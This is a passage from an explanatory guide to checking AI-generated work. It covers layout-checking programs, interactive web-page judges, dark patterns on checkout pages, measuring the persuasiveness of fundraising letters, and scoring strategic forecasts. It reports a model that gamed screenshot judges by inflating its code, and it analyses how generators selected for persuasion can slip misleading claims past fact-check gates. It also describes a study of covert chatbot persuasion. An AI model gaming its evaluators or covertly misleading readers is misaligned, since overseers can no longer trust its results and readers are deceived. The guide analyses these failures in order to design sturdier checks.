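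Suppose programs A and B agree on 74% of layouts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their s values are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's s value, 0.64. If A is better than guessing, its s is 0.8 and it is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. If A rejects a layout that B and C accept, the odds are 56 to 54 that the layout is good, even though A is the most accurate of the three.

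In practice, fewer than half of the layouts were good on 23 of the 26 tasks, so Weaver estimates each program's accuracy on good and bad layouts separately. Zhang and colleagues also had to discard programs that did badly on the labelled examples, because Weaver failed without this filter. Programs written by the same model may also share mistakes, as model judges often do, and their agreement will then make them look accurate.

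The table shows average F1 scores. The last row shows the best result from any of the four ways of combining votes when model judges replaced programs.

| Check | Rooms | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Programs, combined by Weaver | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Programs, simple majority | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Programs, weighted using only the labelled examples | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| The one program that did best on the labelled examples | 0.79 | 0.74 |
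| Model judges, best combination | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the programs as up to seven times better than model judges, but that figure comes from the vote-combining method that worked worst for the judges. When the best results are compared, the programs score 0.84 against the judges' 0.49 for rooms, and 0.79 against 0.59 for posters. These scores are averages, and Weaver scored below 0.5 on two of the 13 poster tasks.

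The programs also helped improve layouts. On five room tasks, a human evaluator accepted 23% of the generator's first attempts. When GPT-5.4 looked at each room and suggested changes, the evaluator accepted 41% of the final versions. When the generator instead revised its layouts using reasons from the checking programs, the evaluator accepted 90%, after an average of just over two attempts.

Nobody has reported results for this method on checkout pages, but the generated posters were written in HTML and CSS, as web pages are, so the programs could measure a page in much the same way. The shop's designer would label ten pages, with notes such as "the total is too far from the button". The check would reflect that designer's preferences, and the shop would need new labels for a page with a different purpose.

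A page can pass the purchase scripts and the layout programs and still confuse customers. Suppose it has two well-placed buttons, "Continue" and "Proceed". One places the order and the other returns to the basket. Customers can't tell which is which from the labels, but the page passes the script because the script is programmed to press the right button.

### Judges that look at the page, and judges that use it

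A model judge can detect that the labels are ambiguous. Detailed criteria seem to help with judging design, as with writing. When Huang and colleagues asked model judges for one overall score per Figma design, the judges' preferences matched those of professional designers in 65.6% of comparisons. Scores on six broad dimensions raised agreement to 71.2%, and a rubric with 22 criteria raised it to 76.6%.

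The Qwen Team tested a similar judge on eight models' attempts at 671 web-development tasks. The judge saw the code and screenshots and scored each page on a checklist of about 26 items, covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. Its ranking of the models was close to the one based on human judgements. The reported correlations imply that the judge and the people put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order.

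On individual comparisons between two pages, however, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time if there were no ties, so ties probably explain part of the low agreement. A ranking is more reliable because it averages over hundreds of pages. The team used two models as judges, and the one that ranked the eight models better was worse at individual comparisons. The shop needs to choose between pages, so agreement on individual comparisons matters more to it than the ranking.

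Screenshots also show only a few states of a page. A judge may see a neat menu of delivery options without learning that it won't open. The Qwen Team therefore built an interactive judge. A model reads the rubric and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a field. An automated browser carries them out and records what happens. A judge model then uses the rubric to score the page's code and images from the recording.

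The difference mattered in training. With judges that saw only screenshots, or screenshots and code, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that never opens an animated menu can give credit for code that merely looks as if it would work. The interactive judge has a recording of what happened after the click, so extra code that changes nothing in the recording earns little credit. With this judge, the model's code length stayed stable and its test scores were higher.

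The team also used the interactive judge to pick the best of four attempts at each task, then trained an unfinished version of one of its models on those attempts. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 in an evaluation by people, and its rating on an automatic benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The human evaluation is stronger evidence because the interactive judge appears to score the benchmark too. Repeating parts of the evaluation could also change a model's benchmark rating by as much as 30 points.

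An earlier experiment found no benefit from interaction. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had experts choose the better of two web pages for each of 654 requests. Human evaluators matched the experts' choices 85% of the time, and the best model judge matched them 70% of the time. An AI agent that operated the pages matched them only 61% of the time, because its errors in planning and in using the pages accumulated. Part of the gap between the agent and the best model judge arose because the agent graded pages one at a time. The best model judge reached only 64% when grading this way. The experiment also used 2025 models, and its agent had to work out its clicks as it went along, whereas the Qwen Team planned every action in advance. The two studies also measured different things, and a judge can be mediocre at predicting preferences but still hard to game.

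An interactive judge can be fooled by a page that displays "Thank you for your order" whenever someone presses "Pay" but sends nothing to the shop. The recording would look correct, but the script that checks the shop's records would catch the fault. A page that passes a higher rung therefore still needs to be tested on the lower ones.

### Designers and public votes

Suppose a page works, has clear labels and satisfies every item on the judge's rubric. A reviewer who has bought a sofa asks whether the delivery crew will carry it upstairs. The answer isn't on the page, and no rubric item covers the question.

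The wording of the shop's question affects what reviewers look for. *UI-Bench* (2025) asked experts, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" This question directs attention to whether the work is usable, while "Which do you prefer?" invites a quick reaction to its appearance. The experts had to view both pages in full, did not know which tool had made them and could not declare a tie. Reviewers may still disagree over taste. *DesignPref* (2025) collected 12,000 comparisons from 20 professional designers and found little consensus.

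Public voting produces far more comparisons. On DesignArena, a website for comparing AI-generated designs, a user enters a request and four anonymous models respond. According to DesignArena's *Methodology*, the user then compares them in pairs, casting five votes in all, and every vote counts equally. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability

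s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A similar leaderboard for web development from the company Arena (2026) had 391,241 votes on 90 models by June.

Such votes measure what appeals to someone during a short trial. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) analysed 123,243 votes on computer-generated 3D objects. One AI model could produce its objects in two formats, and the format with brighter, more vivid rendering was rated 78 points higher, enough to win about 61% of direct comparisons. Yet professionals often find that format harder to animate and edit. Voters could inspect an object's underlying structure before choosing, but they didn't have to use the object for anything. People who vote on checkout pages likewise don't have to spend their own money or wait for a sofa, so they may prefer an attractive page that hides the delivery date.

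Expert judgements differ noticeably from public votes. When two experts re-examined 100 pairs of web pages for Li and colleagues, they matched the original voters' choices only 53% of the time, or 77% excluding ties. The experts agreed with each other 65% of the time, or 91% excluding ties. The disagreement may not mean the voters were wrong, because many had written the request themselves and knew things about what they wanted that the experts didn't.

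The choice of requests also affects a public ranking. *WebDev Arena*, an account of Arena's early leaderboard by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, reports that many votes came from sample requests on the home page, such as building a game of chess. Removing duplicates cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but hardly changed the ranking. Even so, a model can be good at building games but poor at building forms. Arena later added separate categories because landing pages, admin dashboards and browser games require different skills.

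### Purchases, errors and returns

Customers may behave differently from both voters and experts. Reviewers might prefer a checkout form split into five uncluttered steps, while customers with slow phones give up between steps. The shop can test this by randomly assigning visitors to the old or new page, provided it has enough visitors to detect a worthwhile difference.

The shop should record errors and returns as well as completed purchases. Errors include form entries that the page rejects and payments that fail. The shop should count errors per visitor who starts the form, since errors per completed order can fall just because everyone who has trouble leaves. Returns take longer to measure, so the test must track orders for several weeks after the last purchase.

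Suppose the shop sends 10,000 visitors to an honest page and 10,000 to one with a false message, "Only one left. Your basket expires in five minutes."

| Result | Honest page | Page with false message |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 300 | 360 |
| Share returned | 5% | 25% |
| Orders that customers keep | 285 | 270 |

Sales rise by 20%, but customers keep 5% fewer orders because some bought sofas without measuring the room. Designers call such tricks deceptive patterns or dark patterns. Like the bug that raised Bing's revenue by giving people worse results, the false message improves the metric by harming users. An automated system that generates pages and keeps whichever version sells most can arrive at such tricks without anyone asking for them.

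Counting returns doesn't expose every trick. A second page might use a small, pre-ticked box to add a furniture-care plan at $8 a month. Many customers won't notice the charge, so they won't cancel the plan or return the sofa. Orders, revenue and returns would all look good for months. The shop can detect the problem by asking a random sample of buyers, just after they pay, what they have bought and whether they will owe anything more. If many answer incorrectly, the page is misleading them.

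Once someone has identified a trick, a simple check can often prevent it. A script can reload the page and see whether the countdown starts again, or compare the "only one left" message with the stock records. Another can buy a sofa without touching any optional box and confirm that the total includes only the sofa and delivery. The shop should require a page to pass these checks before it enters a sales test, so that higher sales can't make up for a deception.

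### Checking originality

None of these measures would show whether a design is original. A program can measure how much a page differs from other pages, but that is only part of originality. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models design pages for 160 briefs and compared the results with human designs. It split each page into sections, converted images of the sections into lists of numbers and matched similar sections. The method is meant to respond to changes in structure and ignore superficial changes in text, icons or spacing. About 85% of the time, it gave a higher score to a pair that people had called distinct than to a pair they had not.

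| Average difference between two designs (0 to 1) | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same brief, compared with another model's design | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Two briefs with the same goal but different products | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Every model met more than 90% of the briefs' requirements, so a judge that examined one page at a time would miss this repetition. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of other companies' models but changed least between related briefs, so a model can have a distinctive style and still repeat itself. The human designers had adapted public examples, so their designs show the variety of ordinary professional work rather than pure invention. Rusia and colleagues work for Kombai, a company that sells design tools.

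People can also fail to notice that their own work resembles other people's. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) studied 73 people who used the same AI tool on 73 different design problems. They produced only about a dozen distinct designs, even though they had been told to avoid a generic AI look. They were satisfied with their designs and felt that the work was their own. Someone who sees only one page can't tell whether others look like it.

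Difference is also easy to game. A page with its fields in random order would be highly distinctive but worse for everyone. Checking whether an unusual choice serves a purpose takes judgement, and there is little evidence that model judges can do this. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one model to score award-winning designs and images that six AI models had made for the same briefs. On originality, all six averaged 4 to 16 points out of 100 below the award winners. The result is plausible, but no designers checked the scores. One image model, ArtArk, beat the award winners overall, and it shares its name with the account that hosts the benchmark's code. Its lead also depends on originality counting for 30% of the total. The award winners would come out ahead if that weight were more than about 36% for one set of briefs or 43% for the other.

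The shop can therefore use a program to find pages that closely resemble existing ones, then ask designers whether the unusual pages gain anything from being different. It must keep adding recent designs to the comparison set, because a style that is rare this year may be common next year. The shop may not want much originality in a checkout page, because customers know where to find the total and the payment button on a familiar layout. It has more to gain from an original home page.

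## Worked example: checking persuasion

Suppose a charity that pays for cataract operations has a model write hundreds of versions of a fundraising letter. One version contains the sentence "$40 restores one person's sight". The charity wants to send the most persuasive version, but "persuasive" can mean at least four things.

### What counts as success

| Meaning of "persuasive" | How to measure it | What the measure can miss |
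|---|---|---|
| Readers find the letter convincing | Ask them to rate it | They may admire the letter without changing their minds |
| Readers change their view | Ask how much they support the cause before and after reading, and compare them with people who read something unrelated | Expressing support costs nothing, and the change may fade |
| Readers act | Send versions to randomly chosen people and count donations | People may give because the letter misled them |
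| Readers act for good reasons | Tell donors what the letter left out and let them reconsider | Donors may stick to a choice just to seem consistent |

A letter that does well on one of these measures may do badly on another. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, which participants could sign with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving people facts about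 the issue changed attitudes the most and raised signing the least.

The study shows that a charity that wants donations should count donations, but it does not show that attitudes and actions are unrelated. With so few data points, a true correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with both results. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did, so a survey of attitudes might be especially misleading for a letter to past donors.

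### Readers as the measuring instrument

Reading a letter changes the reader, so someone who has read one version can't give a fresh reaction to the next, and each version needs new readers. The more serious problem is that the size of the reaction doesn't show whether the reader learned something or was fooled. One letter might raise donations by explaining how short the operation is, and another might raise them just as much by implying that the surgeons work for free.

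In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. A fact check classified 91% of the theories as false, yet participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 for the arguments against. A charity that chose letters by readers' ratings could likewise favour letters that make false claims.

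Readers are also poor at noticing false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Readers can show the charity how much a letter moves them, but the charity needs other checks to find out whether the letter deserves that reaction.

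One such check is to tell people all the relevant facts and see whether they change their minds. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people each chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Of the people using a search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that promoted them. Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted them.

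Most people who had kept their book therefore still wanted it. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so people could not infer anything about a book's quality from learning that it was sponsored. Donors might react more strongly if they learned that half of their $40 had gone to advertising. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, correcting the model's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The correction was also a persuasive conversation, so the fall does not measure exactly how much of the original belief had depended on falsehoods.

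### Checking the letter before anyone reads it

The sentence "$40 restores one person's sight" implies that an operation costs $40, that it works, and that the donation pays for it. The charity should list such claims separately and compare each with a source, as in the earlier citation checks. A model can do much of this work. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used a model with web search to rate claims for accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough to compare averages over thousands of claims, but a person should check each of the few claims in a letter that will go to 100,000 people, using the charity's accounts as well as public sources.

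A program can confirm that the letter contains the required disclosures, such as the charity's registration number or the share of income it spends on fundraising, and that the print is large enough to read, but not that readers take the disclosures in. When Salvi and colleagues warned participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, and the difference from the unlabelled version could have been due to chance. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling policy messages as written by an AI or a human expert did not affect how persuasive they were, even though most participants believed the labels.

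A disclosure can work without changing donations, because a well-informed reader may still want to give. Asking readers what they understood and remember is a better test. If the letter discloses that 30% of income goes on fundraising, most readers should be able to give roughly that figure afterwards.

The charity can also have a model judge score the letter's argument against a rubric. Useful criteria include whether the letter explains how a donation leads to an operation, whether the evidence supports the promised result, and whether any deadline is real. These criteria assess whether readers should find the letter convincing. The charity should keep this score separate from any prediction of whether readers will find it convincing.

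### Simulated readers

Early attempts to have models predict readers' reactions were discouraging. In Anthropic's 2024 study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, 3,832 people rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rated the claim again. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, moved readers about as much as arguments by human writers. The most persuasive prompt was the one that allowed the model to invent facts. Anthropic also tried using models in place of the readers, but the models' scores did not correlate well with people's. Anthropic suggested that models may be biased towards their own arguments or agree too readily with whatever they read.

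Noise in the human scores may also have contributed, because only three people rated each argument. Suppose readers' shifts on the same argument have a standard deviation of one point, and the arguments' true average shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3. Even a judge that predicted every true average exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.46 with the averages of three readers. Before rejecting a model judge for its low correlation with human scores, a team should work out what correlation a perfect judge would have had.

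A simulated reader is a model that answers as a particular person might. The charity gives the model a description of someone ("a retired nurse in Ohio who gives to two charities") and the letter, then asks how much that person would donate. It repeats this with many descriptions and compares the average answer for each letter.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested the method on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's simulated answers predicted 476 effects with a correlation of 0.85, at least matching the accuracy of human forecasters' predictions. The study has since appeared in *Nature*, with some changes to the data. In a commentary, the economics researcher Steve Bickley stresses that GPT-4 often ranked messages well but predicted effects about twice as large as the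 real ones. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone.

Simulated readers may not be able to choose among similar letters, even with a correlation of 0.85 across 70 experiments. Those experiments covered different subjects, so their effects probably vary much more than those of 20 versions of one appeal. If the letters' true effects varied only a third as much and the prediction errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.47.

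More recent work also gives reasons for caution. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. Models' ratings then matched people's significantly less well, by an amount that varied between models. This matters for the charity because its drafts may differ mainly in wording. According to Stanford (2025), simulated subjects often give biased, sycophantic or insufficiently varied answers. Simulating a specific person is even harder. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports that "digital twins", models built to imitate particular individuals, do not yet reproduce those individuals' views.

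Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) regard simulated answers as an unreliable substitute for human ones. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, they study ways to use the two together, including the prediction-powered estimates described earlier. The charity could similarly use simulated readers to cut 300 letters to 20, then test those 20 on people, along with a few randomly chosen rejects to find out whether the simulation missed good letters.

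### Testing on people

Donations of real money test persuasion much better than ratings do. In one of their four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Participants first chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with a model that discussed an unrelated topic. They did not know whether they were talking to a person. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

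Compared with the unrelated conversation, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1) is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they donated. In the other three experiments, which measured attitudes, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

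A charity keeps a one-off donation even if the donor's enthusiasm fades, so the immediate result may be the right measure for a single appeal. For monthly donations, the charity would have to keep counting donations over time. The stakes in the experiment were also very low, and the participants were paid volunteers. The results for conversations also don't apply directly to letters. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversations with two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages written by the same models.

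Paid participants read what researchers give them, but people at home often throw letters away unread. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates receiving a message from accepting it. Suppose reading letter A raises the chance of a donation by two percentage points, but only a quarter of recipients open it, so mailing it raises the donation rate by 0.5 points. Reading letter B raises the chance by 1.5 points and half of recipients open it, so mailing it raises the rate by 0.75 points. Letter B is the better one to mail, even though letter A would do better in a test that pays people to read both.

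A November 2026 experiment shows how large this gap can be. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. After a month, they randomly divided the users into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

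Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about economics. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert mentions were also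 brief, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably widened the gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some covert mentions were weeks old when they measured the covert effect. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to raise the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, although these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

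The covert group was also slightly more likely to see the chatbot as biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A charity should likewise measure whether recipients still trust it after a mailing, because a letter that raises more money this month could make people less willing to open the next one.

### Whether persuasion costs accuracy

The 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues is the largest test of how making a model more persuasive affects its accuracy. It involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 claims. In one part, they trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

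Other changes had larger effects. Telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. With that combination, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, while the average was 16.0%.

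The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The more persuasive models made more claims of every kind and were less accurate. In the 2026 experiments on attitudes, too, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This is encouraging for the charity, because a letter with ten true claims may work as well as one with seven true and three false. But a check that measures only persuasion would give the model no reason to leave out false claims.

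### A check that puts accuracy first

The charity can combine its checks so that persuasion counts only after the letter passes on accuracy and disclosure:

score = 0 if any claim is false or any required disclosure is missing

score = the measured or predicted increase in donations otherwise

This works like the gate for essential criteria in a rubric, but here the order of the checks matters too. If the charity measures persuasion first, it exposes readers to misleading letters and teaches the generator which falsehoods work.

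Costello and colleagues' results suggest that an accuracy requirement mainly affects misleading arguments. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.9 points when arguing against it. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points, while the decrease, at 11.0, did not change significantly. The increase was smaller partly because in some conversations the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and sometimes argued against it.

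However, this experiment tested an instruction that nobody was selecting or training the model to get around. Suppose the charity's model writes 1,000 letters, of which 300 are misleading because they contain a false claim. The fact check catches 90% of those and rejects none of the others, so 730 letters pass, and 30 of them (4%) are misleading. If false claims make letters no more persuasive, the top-scoring letter has only a 4% chance of being misleading. But if persuasiveness follows a normal distribution and the misleading letters are one standard deviation more persuasive on average, that chance rises to about 42%. With 100,000 letters and the same fact check, it is about 72%.

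A generator can also pass the gate by misleading readers without making false claims. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, the model still raised belief in conspiracy theories by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. A letter could truthfully report that an operation costs $40 and that the charity pays for operations, without mentioning that this year's donations will pay for a new office. To catch this, the charity can ask people factual questions after they read the letter, such as "What will your donation pay for?" The letter should fail if their answers are less accurate than those of people who read a plain summary of the accounts. The questions should vary, because a generator trained against a fixed set could learn to answer those and mislead readers about something else.

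A letter can also pass a fact-checker by being vague. "Your kindness changes everything" contains no claim to check. In the petition experiments, giving people facts about the issue was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, so leaving facts out might not make a letter much less persuasive. The charity can require every letter to state what a donation pays for, what an operation costs and how often it succeeds. A generator may then put these facts where few people look, which is another reason to test what readers remember.

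To test whether the gate keeps out misleading letters, the charity can compare the winners from batches of different sizes, as in the earlier trial with memos. Independent fact-checkers should judge each winning letter's claims and the overall impression it gives. The charity should test many batches of each size, because one winner per size is weak evidence. If the share of misleading winners rises with batch size, the charity should choose among fewer drafts until it has fixed the gate, even if it loses some donations.

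## Worked example: checking strategy

Strategy is harder to check than design or persuasion. The company choosing between Brazil and Mexico will get only one late result, which will depend partly on luck. Competitors also react, so a plan to undercut the largest local seller can look sound and still fail because the seller cuts its own price in the first month. If the company enters Brazil, nobody will see how it would have done in Mexico, so even a profitable entry may have been the wrong choice.

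### Good decisions and good results

People tend to judge decisions by how they turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including everything the decision-maker had known. The students rated the same thinking as better when the result was good, although those who were asked said results shouldn't affect their ratings. A company can limit this bias by having reviewers score each plan before anyone knows the result.

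Luck averages out over many decisions, but it takes a great many. Suppose half of all market entries succeed, and the company wants to show that its planner's choices succeed 55% of the time. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

n = [(1.96·√(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84·√(0.55 · 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

independent decisions. At four a year, that would take 195 years. A planner who succeeded 70% of the time would stand out after about 47 decisions, but few companies enter 47 markets, and entries made in the same recession aren't independent. The company therefore has to rely on checks that give a verdict sooner.

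### Arithmetic and assumptions

As with any memo, exact checks on the budget come first. They may catch fewer faults now. Todd writes that a year ago models made too many spreadsheet errors for their financial projections to be useful, but now they can often produce useful ones in a single attempt. Even when a spreadsheet has no errors, its projections still depend on the assumptions entered into it.

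A program can identify which assumptions matter. Suppose the plan forecasts a yearly profit of $600,000 in Brazil, based on 40,000 customers a year, a margin of $60 on each and fixed costs of $1.8 million. It forecasts $450,000 in Mexico. The program lowers the number of Brazilian customers and finds that Mexico becomes the better choice below 37,500. A shortfall of just over 6% therefore reverses the recommendation, so the company should ask for much better evidence on customer numbers than on, say, office rent.

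This check covers only the assumptions the plan states. If the spreadsheet has no line for a rival's price cut, the program can't vary it, so a reviewer or a model should also list the plan's unstated assumptions. A generator can get past the check by claiming 60,000 customers, which makes the recommendation look safe. The company can discourage that by asking for predictions that can be checked on a fixed date.

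### Three dated predictions

Each prediction needs a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it came true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the results:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The table shows three predictions from the plan, with invented results.

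| Prediction | Probability | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator approves the product by 30 June 2027 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| At least 10,000 customers order by 31 December 2027 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| The largest rival cuts its price by 10% or more by 31 March 2028 | 30% | No | 0.09 |

The average is 0.163. The rule rewards honesty, because if an event's true chance is q, the expected score for answering p is

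(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the answer, and it is smallest when p equals q. A planner who thinks the chance is 60% but writes 90% to impress the finance director adds 0.09 to the expected score.

Breaking the plan into steps can also correct an overly hopeful impression of it. The plan needs regulatory approval, 10,000 customers and no price war. Nobody can order before the regulator approves the product, so the 60% chance of getting the customers already includes the chance of approval. But success may provoke the rival. If there is a 40% chance that the rival would cut its price once the company had 10,000 customers, the chance that all three steps go well is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A reader who saw only the separate forecasts of 80%, 60% and 30% might well have guessed higher.

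Three predictions are too few to judge a planner. Suppose the planner's probabilities are exactly right, and the rival would cut its price only 15% of the time if the company missed its target. The planner would still score worse than 0.25 about 23% of the time.

With many predictions, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. Suppose a planner gives 50 events an 80% chance and another 50 a 20% chance, and 35 of the first group and 15 of the second happen. Reliability is 0.01, because each stated probability was ten percentage points too extreme. Resolution is 0.04, uncertainty is 0.25, and the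 score is 0.22. This planner can tell likely events from unlikely ones but is overconfident, and overconfidence is fairly easy to correct.

A good score shows that the planner understands the market, not that the plan is good. A planner who gives a doomed plan a 5% chance of success will score very well when it fails. Planners can also choose easy predictions, or make one come true by offering discounts so large that the 10,000 orders lose money. Someone other than the planner should therefore choose the questions and include one about profit.

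The predictions also don't compare Brazil with Mexico. The company needs conditional forecasts for that, such as the chance of a profit in each country if it goes there, and it can score only the forecast for the country it chooses. A conditional forecast can also mislead. If the company would enter Brazil only in a boom, sales there might be high because of the boom rather than the entry. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

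### How well models forecast

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half come from prediction markets and similar sites, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

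The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute lists the same limitation. A more recent test on Metaculus, a forecasting site, used current human forecasts. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals individually ranked above every bot.

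These results may not carry over to a market-entry plan. On ForecastBench's market questions, most forecasters see the market's estimate from ten days before the forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating this estimate would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the estimate and 51.5 when they didn't. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the estimate they were shown, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

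No prediction market exists for whether a particular company will win 10,000 customers in Brazil. The baseline models are weaker than the leading systems, which can search for evidence, so 51.5 is probably too pessimistic. But parity on questions that come with a good estimate is weak evidence of how models would do without one. The company has more reason to trust models on the exchange rate or inflation, because 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on data-based questions in the institute's preliminary results.

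Once a question has an answer, developers can also use the forecast's Brier score as a training reward, but the feedback is noisy. If an event's true chance is 60%, answering 60% rather than 70% improves the score by only 0.01 on average, while the difference between the two answers' scores shifts by 0.2 depending on whether the event happens. Detecting the improvement reliably takes about 750 such questions. A single company's plans won't supply that many, so training has to draw on questions from many fields. Torchcast, whose three entries led the institute's preliminary ranking in July, told the institute that it combines models it trained itself with commercial ones, but the ranking doesn't show how much the training contributed.

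### Testing on the past

Past events immediately provide thousands of questions with known answers, but those answers may also be available to the model, a problem researchers call leakage. They may be in its training data. Even if that data ends before the event, a search for older articles can return a page that someone updated later.

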